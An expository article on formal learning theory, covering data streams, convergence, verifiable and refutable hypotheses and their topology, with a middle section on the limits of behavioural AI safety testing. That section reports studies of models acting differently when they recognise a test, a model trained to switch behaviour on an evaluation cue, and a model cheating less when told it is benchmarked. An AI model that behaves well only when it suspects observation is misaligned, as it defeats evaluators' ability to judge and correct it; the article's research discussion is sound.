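# Formal learning theory: which hypotheses data can verify or refute, at once or in the limit

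## Data streams, methods and convergence

Formal learning theory is a branch of epistemology, closely tied to logic and computer science, that studies what an inquirer can find out from observations, and in what sense. It starts from the old problem that general claims go beyond any finite number of observations. However many black ravens an ornithologist has seen, the next one may be white. Many philosophers have therefore looked for weaker support than proof, such as a high probability or a degree of confirmation. Learning theorists still aim at truth but, as Schulte explains in *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference* (2005), they do not require the inquirer ever to be certain she has reached it. They ask whether some method would lead her to the right answer about a given hypothesis, whatever she observes.

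The tradition that philosophers call formal learning theory began without probabilities and added them later. Psychologists use "learning theory" differently, for the empirical study of how people and animals learn, and computer scientists often use it for a statistical theory about generalising from random examples while keeping the probability of a large error small.

The central idea of formal learning theory is older than the theory. The pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce imagined an ancient Greek who has watched the tide rise every half-day and provisionally accepts that it always will. In a passage that Lin quotes in *Convergence to the Truth*, Peirce says the Greek is justified because he follows a method which, "persisted in, must eventually correct any error that it leads us into". Hans Reichenbach applied the same idea to estimating probabilities, and his student Hilary Putnam developed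 it into a general framework. In 1963 Putnam used the framework to criticise Rudolf Carnap, who had proposed numerical functions to measure how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam asked whether the true generalisation, whichever it was, would eventually receive a degree of confirmation above one half, and he argued that Carnap's functions were worse at detecting general patterns than other methods would be. In 1965 he extended the standard to mathematical problems, using predicates that a machine settles by trial and error. E. Mark Gold published a similar account of computation in the limit the same year. Gold's 1967 paper examined how a language learner might settle on the right grammar from a growing supply of sentences. Kevin Kelly's book *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996) recast the theory in terms of topology, and most of the definitions below follow his.

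The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), which Schulte last revised in June 2026, describes the subject as a means-ends analysis of which methods reach a given goal in a given problem. These writers do not offer a universal scientific method, because a rule that helps an inquirer in one problem may keep her from succeeding in another.

### The raven problem

An ornithologist examines ravens one after another to find out whether all ravens are black. She records B for a black raven and N for a non-black one. If she continued forever, her observations would form an infinite sequence, such as B, B, N, B, and so on, which learning theorists call a data stream. At any given time, she has seen only a finite beginning of it. The stream containing only B represents a world in which, as Lin puts it, every raven she observed would be black if the inquiry were to continue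 indefinitely.

In this setting, a hypothesis is a claim whose truth depends only on the data stream, so the theory identifies it with the set of streams on which it is true. "All ravens are black" is the set whose only member is the stream B, B, B, …, and "not all ravens are black" is the set of all other streams. Representing claims this way is useful because it ignores their wording. Two claims that are true on exactly the same streams pose the same problem for an inquirer, so restating a claim in a different vocabulary does not make it easier to test.

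The ornithologist's background assumptions are also a set of streams, usually written K, which contains every stream that may occur for all she knows. Lin states an assumption that many presentations of the raven problem leave tacit: either all ravens are black, or the ornithologist would eventually find a counterexample if she kept looking. This rules out a white raven that spends its life in a valley no ornithologist visits. If she cannot rule it out, the most she can hope to get right is the claim that all the ravens she will ever observe are black.

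Stronger assumptions make the problem easier. Suppose the inquirer knew that any non-black raven would appear among the first hundred birds. A hundred observations would then settle for good whether all ravens are black, even though the hypothesis itself is the same. So we can only say how testable a claim is relative to what the inquirer already assumes.

A method is a function, written δ, that takes any finite sequence of observations and returns either one of the competing hypotheses or a question mark, which stands for "no conclusion yet". For example, δ(B, B, N) might be "not all ravens are black". The output may represent a belief or a provisional posit, and the ornithologist may arrive at it by calculation or by instinct. The method need not be computable, although much of the later theory adds that requirement.

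The remaining definition is the one on which everything else rests. Let ε be a data stream and let ε|n be its first n observations. In the formulation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Basic Formal Definitions*, a method δ converges to a hypothesis H on ε by time n if

δ(ε|m) = H for every m ≥ n.

That is, from the nth observation onwards, the method always outputs H. A method is reliable for a problem if, on every stream in K, it converges to the hypothesis that is true on that stream. By this strict standard, a method is unreliable if it would fail in some world that the ornithologist cannot exclude, even if a lucky bias towards the right answer would lead it to settle on the truth in the actual world.

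### A bold method and a sceptical one

Suppose an ornithologist follows a bold method. After seeing one black raven, she conjectures that all ravens are black, and she keeps this conjecture until a non-black raven appears. From then on she conjectures that not all ravens are black. If the stream is B, B, B, …, she is right from the first observation onwards. If the first non-black raven comes at position k, she may be wrong before position k, but she is right from then on. Every stream in K is one of these two kinds, so the bold method is reliable.

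The bold ornithologist's sceptical colleague says only what the data entail. He withholds judgement while every raven observed so far is black, and concludes that not all ravens are black when a non-black one appears. On any stream with a non-black raven, he reaches the truth at the same observation as she does, without having made any mistakes. On the stream B, B, B, … he withholds judgement for ever. His method is unreliable because, although he says nothing false on that stream, he never answers the question.

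He fails on one stream out of infinitely many, but it is the only one on which "all ravens are black" is true, so his method cannot reach that answer when it is correct.

In this argument against scepticism, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the unusual concession that the next raven may be white no matter how many black ones came before. It objects only that the sceptic misses the goal of reaching the right answer in the end, without appealing to the uniformity of nature or accusing him of irrationality. He may reply that he never had that goal. William James named two aims for a believer, to believe truth and to shun error, and here they conflict. If the first non-black raven is the thousandth bird, the bold ornithologist has by then asserted a falsehood 999 times and the sceptic not once, so someone who cares only about never asserting a falsehood should side with the sceptic.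 The argument shows only that anyone who wants the right answer in the end, whichever answer that is, must at some point assert more than the data entail, because on the all-black stream a finite record never entails the generalisation.

The bold method can fail on other questions. Suppose the ornithologist knows that either all but finitely many ravens are black or all but finitely many are non-black. Any finite record is consistent with both hypotheses, so if she picks one and keeps it until the data contradict it, as the bold method did, she will keep it for ever, even if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reliable rule for the equivalent problem about swans, which is to switch hypotheses whenever more than 70 per cent of the birds seen so far have the colour that the rival hypothesis favours. This works because the exceptions eventually run out, after which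 the proportion of birds with the majority colour approaches 100 per cent.

The bold method's wrong conjectures on some streams do not count against it in this kind of assessment, as long as they were unavoidable. Kelly, describing his own research, borrows from computer science the view that a procedure is justified by a proof that no other could do better. No method for the raven problem reaches the truth on every stream without risking error along the way.

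### Why no signal marks the moment of convergence

The ornithologist who follows the bold method knows in advance that she will end up with the right answer, but she may never know that she already has it. Schulte borrows James's phrase that "no bell tolls" when science has found the truth. Schulte and Juhl (1996), in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*, quote James's contrast between absolutists, who think that people can both attain the truth and know when they have done so, and empiricists, who think that people may attain it but "cannot infallibly know when".

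Even a cleverer method could not always signal that its verdict is final. Suppose we add to the bold method an alarm meant to go off once its verdict is final, and that on the all-black stream it goes off after n ravens. The alarm can depend only on what the ornithologist has observed, namely n black ravens, so it also goes off on a stream in K that begins with the same n black ravens and continues with a white one. One observation later, she has to reverse her verdict. An alarm that is never wrong can therefore never go off on the all-black stream. On every other stream it can go off at the first non-black raven, which settles the question with certainty.

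The same pair of streams shows why she cannot fix a sample size beforehand. Lin distinguishes two guarantees that differ only in the order of their quantifiers. Uniform convergence means that there is a number n such that, on every stream, the method gives the true answer from the nth observation on. Pointwise convergence means that every stream has such an n, which may differ from stream to stream. No method converges uniformly in the raven problem. For any n, the all-black stream and the stream whose first white raven comes at n + 1 agree up to n, so a method gives the same output on both at that point, and the output cannot be true on both. The bold method does achieve pointwise convergence, which is what learning theorists normally mean by convergence.

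A serious weakness of guaranteeing only eventual convergence is that this doesn't settle what to believe today. Carnap pressed this worry in 1945, and Schulte shows how far it goes. If we change a reliable method's output on one finite record in any way we like, the method still converges to the truth on every stream, because a single output makes no difference in the limit. An ornithologist could insist for her first thousand black ravens that not all ravens are black, then adopt the bold method and still count as reliable. Convergence is thus a minimum requirement. For the theory to give advice about the present, we have to add a further goal, and learning theorists have most studied the goal of reversing one's verdict as seldom as possible.

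### The classes of hypothesis

The raven problem shows two grades of success. A white raven proves that not all ravens are black, but if all ravens are black, a method can only settle on that answer without ever proving it. Each grade can apply to reaching the answer "true", the answer "false", or whichever is correct, which gives six classes. The examples assume that any sequence of black and non-black ravens may occur.

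| | With finite data | In the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifiable** | If the claim is true, some finite body of data entails it. *Some raven is not black.* | Some method converges to "true" exactly when the claim is true. *Only finitely many ravens are non-black.* |
| **Refutable** | If the claim is false, some finite body of data contradicts it. *All ravens are black.* | Some method converges to "false" exactly when the claim is false. *Non-black ravens keep turning up without end.* |
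| **Decidable** | The claim is both verifiable and refutable. *The first raven is black.* | Some method converges to the correct verdict, whether the claim is true or false. *Exactly one raven is non-black.* |

In Kelly's topological version, the verifiable claims are the open sets of streams and the refutable claims are the closed sets. The classes overlap, and every claim in the left-hand column also belongs in the right-hand one. Schulte and Juhl point out that any refutable claim is decidable in the limit. The bold method does this by outputting "true" until the data contradict the claim and "false" from then on. For a verifiable claim, a method can start with "false" and switch to "true" when the data establish the claim.

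"Exactly one raven is non-black" is harder to settle. No finite record entails it, because a second non-black raven may still appear, and if every raven is black, no finite record contradicts it either. An ornithologist can still decide it in the limit by saying "false" until the first non-black raven appears, "true" after that, and "false" again if a second appears.

"Only finitely many ravens are non-black" is harder still, and it shows why the upper right-hand cell reads "exactly when". Suppose she says "true" after each black raven and "false" after each non-black one. If the claim is true, non-black ravens eventually stop appearing, and she says "true" from then on. If it is false, she says "false" infinitely often but may also keep returning to "true", so she may never settle on an answer.

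## First check whether the complete record would settle the claim

Identifying a hypothesis with a set of data streams presupposes that the complete stream fixes whether the hypothesis is true. Many claims fail this condition. "All ravens are black" fails it if the ornithologist cannot rule out the white raven in the unvisited valley, because the stream B, B, B, … would be the same with or without that bird. So anyone who wants to classify a claim should first try to write it as a set of streams. The attempt fails if two possibilities yield the same complete stream although the claim is true in one and false in the other. In that case no method can settle the claim, even in the limit, and the proof takes three lines:

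1. Let w and v be two possibilities with the same complete stream ε, and let the claim be true in w and false in v.
2. A method's verdict after n observations depends only on ε|n, so the method gives the same sequence of verdicts in w as in v.
3. If that sequence settles on "true", the method is wrong in v. If it settles on "false", the method is wrong in w. If it never settles, the method finds the right answer in neither.

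One-sided success is also impossible. To verify the claim in the limit, a method would have to converge to "true" in w but not in v, which the second line rules out. The proof applies however ingenious the method is and however much computing power it has. It also applies to an inquirer who chooses her own experiments, as long as every experiment she runs would give the same results in w and v.

The proof requires that the inquirer's background assumptions allow both w and v. If they rule out either one, the proof doesn't apply to that pair.

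### Claims about what an AI system would do

Safety claims about AI systems often concern circumstances that may never arise. Someone may claim that a language model would refuse to help make a weapon however a user worded the request, or that it would behave the same if it believed nobody was watching. Here "believed" requires only that the model's responses vary with signs that somebody is testing it, such as the phrasing of a prompt, and not that it has anything like human beliefs.

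Suppose an evaluator gives a model a series of tasks. For each task, she either includes signs of observation or leaves them out, and she secretly records the response either way. The claim is that, on every task, the model would have responded the same way under the other condition. Any complete record she might collect fits two possible models. One would have given the recorded responses under either condition, while the other would have responded differently under the condition she didn't choose. The claim is true only of the first. Alternating the conditions doesn't help, because she still sees only one of the two responses to each task.

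She might object that the difference would be obvious if the model refused whenever the signs were present and complied whenever they were absent. If she had tossed a coin to decide which tasks carried the signs, it would be absurd to call this a coincidence. But that reasoning assumes the two groups of tasks were alike on average. This is an assumption about chances, and like many assumptions about causes, she can't verify it from the record alone.

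Sometimes a small change of wording avoids the problem. "The model will never send a password to an outsider in a logged session" is about the record, and one leaked password there would refute it. "The model would never send a password to an outsider, whatever anyone asked of it" also covers requests that nobody ever makes. A safety case (a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) may need the stronger claim, but test logs are direct evidence only for the weaker one.

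### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a probabilistic version of this argument for tests of language models. An evaluation regime E is a testing protocol, and H_E is the finite set of interaction histories that evaluators can observe under it. An alignment hypothesis θ specifies how the model acts in every possible history, including those outside H_E. It does this through a policy π_θ(a | h, z), which gives the probability of action a after history h when the model receives a signal z that correlates with being under test. Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are indistinguishable under E if

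P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every dataset D that E can produce.

The theorem applies when evaluators observe behaviour only on the finite set H_E, policies may depend on z, and two different hypotheses have policies that agree on H_E but disagree elsewhere. No behavioural test using E can then identify which of the two is true. This follows because the probability of an observed history is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the model's actions, averaged over z. The two policies agree on H_E for every signal that can occur in testing, so all the factors are the same under both hypotheses, and so are the probabilities of the resulting datasets.

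The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that such a pair exists. Even two policies that ignored z could agree on every tested prompt and disagree on an untested one, which is the old problem of induction. If a policy depends on z, more testing of the same kind may not help, because a model that responds to signs of a test can behave well on every new prompt that carries them.

The theorem also assumes that the record contains only test transcripts. If a developer logs the model's behaviour in real use too, the record will include any misbehaviour logged there, so a claim about logged behaviour can be refutable even if the tests alone could never have settled it.

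Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with two simulated agents that have to cross a ten-by-ten grid containing lava. Guardrails always lined the bridge in the tests, but only half the time in simulated deployment. One agent avoided lava everywhere, while the other took a risky short cut when there were too few guardrails. Each agent ran 100,000 episodes in each setting. In the tests, the first failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. In deployment, the first failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48.381 per cent.

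To show that a language model can follow such a policy, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on about 1,500 examples. Each training prompt opened with one of two instructions. The model had to output the label REFUSE after the one that signalled an evaluation and COMPLY after the one that signalled deployment. On new prompts with the same two instructions, it gave the right label 100 per cent of the time. He then tested it on 2,880 cases in which the instructions were reworded but kept their meaning, half signalling evaluation and half deployment. The model gave the right label in only 459 of them, or 15.9 per cent. Two thirds of its outputs contained no valid label, and it produced COMPLY only once.

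The first result shows that a small model can learn to switch its behaviour on a cue. It doesn't show that ordinary training tends to produce such a switch, because Santos-Grueiro trained the switch in directly, and a one-word label is a weak proxy for behaviour. Most of the failures with reworded instructions were outputs in the wrong format, so the fall from 100 to 15.9 per cent doesn't clearly show, as he claims, that the model selected a different policy in roughly 84 per cent of cases. If anything, these failures help evaluators, since a switch that misfires when someone rewords an instruction is easier to expose.

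Santos-Grueiro notes that the theorem limits what behavioural tests can identify but does not make them uninformative. A failed test reveals a real fault, and a passed test excludes every hypothesis on which the model would have failed. The remaining hypotheses include both that the model is safe everywhere and that it complies only under test. The theorem gives no reason to think that a compliant model is deceptive.

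### How often models recognise tests

How much this matters in practice depends on whether models can tell tests from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, September 2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether its purpose was to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance. The score, AUROC, is roughly the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each outscored their predecessors.

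These scores measure what models can do when asked. A model may never raise the question on its own, or may raise it without changing what it does. It may also answer dishonestly, which Li and colleagues did not test. They did find a flaw in this kind of measurement. The scores on real-use transcripts should not have depended on which model generated the transcripts, but this accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation.

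Anthropic looks for unprompted recognition by its models that they are being tested by reading their internal activations, the numbers a network computes while producing its output. According to hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness* of the company's April 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview, the model considered, without saying so, that it might be under test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Anthropic also found internal signs of awareness with no mention in the output in 6.5 per cent of single conversation turns. The model mentioned the possibility in only 1.1 per cent, so someone who read only the output would have missed most of the cases.

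A LessWrong post of 12 November, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), reports higher figures. Anthropic found evaluation awareness in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. A transcript counted only if a judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. That standard is stricter than the April one as hugobowne describes it, so the 29 and 43 per cent figures are not part of one trend. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates in which direction, or by how much, the awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, we know that awareness affected some choices but not what the model would have chosen otherwise.

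### Glymour's mental architectures and Bub's reply

Psychologists had already met this problem in studying the human mind. Many cognitive neuropsychologists picture the mind as a set of modules that pass information to one another. For example, one module might analyse the sounds of a heard word and pass the result to a store of known words. To work out how the modules connect, researchers compare healthy people with patients whose brain damage has removed some abilities and spared others. It is particularly useful to find one patient who understands spoken but not written words and another who understands written but not spoken words.

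According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Clark Glymour argued in 1994 that no method is guaranteed to find the true architecture, even given exhaustive evidence of this kind, because no amount of evidence about stimuli and responses can tell some architectures apart. As a simplified example, suppose that a heard word passes through a single module in one architecture and through two in succession in another, with no other connections between them. If damage always disables a module completely, losing either of the two has the same effect as losing the single one. The patients' records would then be the same under both architectures, so a method that uses only the records would have to give the same answer for both.

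Jeffrey Bub replied in the same year that a complete set of behavioural observations would reveal the module structure of a normal mind, given certain restrictive assumptions about how modules connect. Under those assumptions, there is a reliable method that represents each architecture as a graph, with an arrow from one module to another that it uses. Each graph allows certain paths through the modules, and one graph is more constrained than another if it allows only some of the other's paths. The method always conjectures a graph that fits the data and is as constrained as possible. If people could repeat only words they knew, for instance, the graph would have no route from hearing to speech that bypasses the store of known words. Once someone repeated a nonsense word, the method would have to add one.

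Bub's result is consistent with Glymour's. Glymour's pairs of architectures yield the same record, and Bub's assumptions rule out at least one member of each pair. Adopting those assumptions doesn't show that a real brain satisfies them.

### Remedies and what they assume

When two possibilities would produce the same record, an evaluator can either exclude one by assumption, as Bub did, or collect a richer record in which they differ. AI systems offer unusual opportunities to do the latter because they are software. An evaluator can save a model's state, give it a task, restore the saved state, give it the same task with one sign of testing added, and compare the responses. If the model is deterministic, a single difference refutes the claim that it always responds the same way with and without the sign, although no number of matching pairs can verify it. Most language models choose their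 words partly at random, so evaluators have to compare how often each response occurs over many runs.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, made this kind of comparison with two Anthropic models on a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice opened the prompt with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate dropped to 7 per cent. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with a fall from 57 to 53 per cent. The comparison covers a single environment, and peralice calls work done in a couple of days "very tentative".

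Other experiments disagree about the size of such effects. In a preprint that Fadelli describes in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas along with a rule that conflicted with a value such as sympathy. On average over 32 values, the models followed the rule more often when told that their answers might be monitored than when told that they would not be, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. The researchers worded the rule differently for each value, so they could not fully separate the effect of the value from that of the wording. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements that they are under test have little effect on their behaviour. The studies differ in models,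 tasks and cues, so one model's sensitivity is a poor guide to another's.

All such comparisons assume that the reset restores everything relevant, including any stored memories and the state of outside tools. They also assume that the added line changes only whether the model thinks it is being observed, although the word "benchmark" might also remind it to follow the rules. Fable 5.2 may still have suspected a test in some of the runs without the line. If suspicion makes it behave better, 34 per cent understates how often it would cheat on this task when it suspected nothing.

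A different approach is to make tests resemble real use so closely that the model has nothing to react to. Santos-Grueiro proves a bound on how far its behaviour can then vary. Let V be the largest difference, over all sets of actions, between their probability under test and in deployment, and let I be the information that the available signs carry about which of the two settings the model is in. If both settings are equally likely beforehand, then

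V ≤ √(2I).

If the signs carry no information, the model must behave the same in both settings on average. If they carry 0.02 nats (a unit of information), the probability of a given behaviour can differ between the settings by at most 0.2, and from 0.5 nats upwards the bound allows any difference. The bound is hard to apply because evaluators would have to know which signs a model can pick up. One proposal is to have the model under study rewrite the end of a real conversation. Li and colleagues tried this with up to the last nine messages, but the transcripts still bore traces of the model that originally wrote them.

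Santos-Grueiro's preferred remedy is to inspect the model's internal states. Two models that respond identically in every test can still compute those responses differently, and a record that includes the computations would distinguish them. Outside evaluators often lack the access this requires. Investigators must also know what an internal pattern means, and Santos-Grueiro says current tools may not establish that well enough for robust guarantees.

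Researchers can also intervene on a model's internal states. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations until it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They could check whether the adjustment had worked because they had trained the difference into the model themselves.

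Anthropic had no such check when it suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. The suppression modestly increased some misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, according to a passage from the company's report quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic considered two explanations. The model might be more willing to assist misuse in real use than the tests had indicated. Or wondering whether a request is a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also do this in real use and the suppression had disabled a safeguard. This experiment cannot show which explanation is right, although they have different implications for how safe the model is with real users.

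When none of these remedies is available, the evaluator has to assume a link between behaviour she has observed and behaviour she has not. She might assume that training favours simple policies and that behaving the same everywhere is simpler than switching on a cue. Santos-Grueiro objects that his model learned to switch from about 1,500 examples, but he rewarded the switch, so his result doesn't show how often it would arise without such a reward. The record cannot test her assumption, because it would look the same if the assumption were false. Evidence from related models may make the assumption more or less plausible, but such evidence can mislead. In peralice's comparison, Fable 5.1 nearly ignored the benchmark line, and anyone who therefore expected Fable 5.2 to ignore it would have been wrong. At least one outside evaluator has refused to make such an assumption. According to *A Calibrated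 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

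## Claims that finite data can verify or refute

Once an evaluator has written a claim as a set of data streams, she can ask whether a finite part of the record would ever settle it. Suppose she runs a system repeatedly, writing 1 for a run with an incident (whatever the operators have agreed to count as a failure) and 0 for a run without one. The data streams are the infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. She makes no assumptions yet about which of them may occur, so K contains them all.

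After n runs on a stream ε, she knows only that the true stream begins with ε|n. Her information state, written [ε|n], is the set of all streams in K that begin this way. Further runs can't add streams to it. Her data entail a hypothesis H if [ε|n] ⊆ H, that is, if H is true on every stream she can't yet exclude. They refute H if H is false on all of those streams.

### Open, closed and clopen sets

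A hypothesis H is open if

for every stream ε in H, there is an n such that [ε|n] ⊆ H.

If an open hypothesis is true, some finite beginning of the data entails it. A hypothesis is closed if its negation is open, and clopen if it is both open and closed.

"An incident will occur" is open, because the first 1 verifies it. It isn't closed, because it is false on the stream 0, 0, 0, … but no finite number of clean runs refutes it. Its negation, "no incident will ever occur", is therefore closed but not open. "No incident in the first 1,000 runs" is clopen, because after 1,000 runs it is either true on every stream in the evaluator's information state or false on every one.

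Schulte and Juhl use an equivalent test for closed sets that is often quicker. They call a stream a limit point of H if no finite part of it refutes H, and a set is closed exactly when it contains all its limit points. So to show that a claim isn't closed, we need only find one stream on which the claim is false but no finite part refutes it. For "an incident will occur", that stream is 0, 0, 0, ….

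Genin (2018), in *The Topology of Statistical Inquiry*, connects these sets with two problems that open Karl Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. A hypothesis poses the problem of induction on a stream if it is true there but the data never entail it, and the problem of metaphysics if it is false there but the data never refute it. A hypothesis is open exactly when it never poses the problem of induction, and closed exactly when it never poses the problem of metaphysics. In the incident example, both problems arise only on the all-zero stream, where "no incident will ever occur" poses the problem of induction and "an incident will occur" poses the problem of metaphysics.

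### The verifiability theorem

The definition of an open set doesn't mention methods. One might therefore hope that a clever method could certify a claim without ever being wrong, even where the data never entail it. A theorem in Genin's dissertation rules this out. In the terms used here, a verifier for H is a method that outputs either "true" or a question mark and meets two conditions:

1. It never outputs "true" on a stream where H is false.
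2. On every stream where H is true, it converges to "true".

**Theorem.** H has a verifier if and only if H is open.

*If H is open, it has a verifier.* Let the method output "true" whenever the data entail H, and a question mark otherwise. It is never wrong, because the true stream always belongs to the current information state. If H is true on ε, there is an n such that [ε|n] ⊆ H, because H is open. Every later information state is a subset of [ε|n], so the method outputs "true" from the nth run onwards.

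*If H has a verifier, it is open.* Let δ be the verifier, and let ε be any stream on which H is true. By the second condition, there is an n at which δ(ε|n) is "true". Every stream in [ε|n] begins with the same n observations, so δ outputs "true" on it as well, and by the first condition H is true there. Hence [ε|n] ⊆ H. Since ε could be any stream in H, H is open.

The second half of the proof needs only one verdict of "true". A method that is never wrong can't give that verdict before the data entail the hypothesis, so an infallible alarm could never go off on the ornithologist's all-black stream. Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, conclude that a method must "leap beyond the information available" and risk error to reach a truth that the data never entail.

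The verifier built in the first half never retracts a verdict of "true", so Genin adds a third equivalent condition, that H has a verifier which never retracts. Requiring verdicts of "true" to be permanent as well as free from error doesn't reduce the number of verifiable claims.

Applying the theorem to the negation of H shows that the refutable claims are exactly the closed ones, so the decidable claims are exactly the clopen ones. These results don't limit how long an inquirer may have to wait. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (2022) gives the example of watching a computer program run. "This program will halt" is verifiable and "this program will never halt" is refutable, but there is no limit on how many steps either may take. "This program will halt in under a hundred steps" is decidable because a hundred steps are enough to settle it.

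The same proof works for other kinds of data. In one of Genin's examples, an inquirer measures a real number ever more precisely, so her information states are shrinking open intervals. Suppose the number is a temperature. "It is above 100 degrees" is verifiable, because if it is true, a precise enough measurement will rule out 100 and everything below. It isn't refutable, because if the temperature is exactly 100, every measurement is also consistent with a slightly higher value. In this setting, the only decidable claims are those true at every temperature or at none. Genin and Kelly extend the theorem to random samples, allowing a small chance of error instead of requiring certainty.

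### Combining claims

An evaluator can often classify a complicated claim from its parts. Any disjunction of verifiable claims is verifiable, even an infinite one. If the disjunction is true on a stream, at least one member is true there, and the finite data that entail that member also entail the disjunction. For example, "an incident will occur" is the infinite disjunction "an incident will occur at run 1, or at run 2, and so on."

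A conjunction of finitely many verifiable claims is also verifiable. If k verifiable claims are all true on ε, the first n₁ observations entail the first claim, the first n₂ entail the second, and so on up to n_k. If n is the largest of these numbers, the first n observations entail all k claims.

With infinitely many claims, there may be no largest number of observations needed. For every n, the claim "run n is clean" is verifiable, because we can verify it by observing that run. The conjunction of these claims, "no incident will ever occur", isn't verifiable. Even if every run is clean, the nth claim takes n runs to verify, so no finite record covers them all. Genin's example is that we can verify that bread will nourish us for any given number of days, but not that it always will.

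Negation reverses these rules. Any conjunction of refutable claims is refutable, but only finite disjunctions are guaranteed to be. For example, a developer's promise that a system will never leak a password, never delete a backup, and so on through an endless list is refutable, because a single violation refutes it. By contrast, "incidents will eventually stop" is an infinite disjunction of the refutable claims "no incident after run 1", "no incident after run 2" and so on. No finite record refutes it, because the latest incident could always be the last. The claims that a method can verify in the limit are countable unions of closed sets like this one.

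The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if we count tautologies and contradictions as verifiable, the rules for verifiable claims are the axioms that define a topology. A contradiction counts as verifiable because it is true on no data stream, so it is never true without the data entailing it. Since verifiable claims are the open sets of this topology, learning theorists can apply existing theorems about open sets to questions about evidence.

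### Popper's weaker demand

Popper held that scientific statements "must be capable of conflicting with possible, or conceivable observations". A statement can meet this requirement without being refutable. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example that the first raven is black and some other raven is not. This claim conflicts with observing a white first raven, but if every raven is black, it is false and no finite record refutes it. The claim is verifiable by the rule for finite conjunctions, as a black first raven followed by a white one would establish it.

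A hypothesis can also be refutable without meeting Popper's demand. A tautology conflicts with no observation, but it is refutable in the technical sense, which requires only that the data refute a hypothesis on every stream where it is false. A tautology is false on no stream, so it meets this requirement.

Schulte and Juhl offer two ways to make Popper's idea precise. A critical test of H is a finite sequence of observations that refutes H, and they call H *falsifiable* if it has at least one. "The first swan is white" meets this lenient standard, but once the first swan has turned out white, no later observation can refute the claim. They therefore call H *always falsifiable* if every finite sequence of observations has some extension that refutes H, which means that H could still fail a test no matter how many it has passed.

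Both notions correspond to standard ideas in topology. H is dense in a finite sequence e if every stream that begins with e is a limit point of H, which means that no extension of e refutes H. H is nowhere dense if it isn't dense in any e. Every e then has an extension that refutes H, which is what "always falsifiable" means. H has a critical test exactly when it isn't dense in the empty sequence, the record before any observation.

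Applied to incident records, with no restriction on K, the four properties come apart as follows.

| Claim | Verifiable | Refutable | Has a critical test | Always falsifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An incident will occur | yes | no | no | no |
| No incident will ever occur | no | yes | yes | yes |
| No incident in the first 1,000 runs | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The first run is clean and some later run is not | yes | no | yes | no |
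| There will be between one and three incidents in all | no | no | yes | yes |
| Each run either has an incident or does not | yes | yes | no | no |

Schulte and Juhl single out claims like "between one and three incidents". A fourth incident would refute this claim whenever it occurred, so the claim can be tested indefinitely. But if no incident ever occurs, the claim is false and no test will ever refute it. "There are exactly 37 elementary particles" has the same structure. Someone who values a theory for remaining open to refutation may prefer such a claim to "no incident in the first 1,000 runs", whereas someone who wants to be sure of catching a false claim should prefer the latter.

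Computer scientists draw a related distinction between two kinds of program property, which Alpern and Schneider (1985) characterised topologically in *Defining Liveness*. A liveness property requires that "something good" eventually happens while a program runs, and a safety property, as it is usually described informally, requires that something bad never happens. As Manolios and Trefler (2003) summarise the account, safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties the dense ones. A safety property is therefore a refutable claim, while no finite record could refute a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The raven claim, for instance, splits into "the first raven is black", which is closed, and "some raven is not black", which is dense. Splitting a claim this way shows an inquirer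 which part of it her tests could refute.

Dale (2022), in *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing*, objects that a claim can be "always falsifiable" with no limit on how long we might wait for a critical test. Adapted to incidents, his example is the claim that no even-numbered run ever has an incident. This is always falsifiable because there is always another even-numbered run to come. But an auditor who happens to read the logs of odd-numbered runs first could read a million of them without testing the claim.

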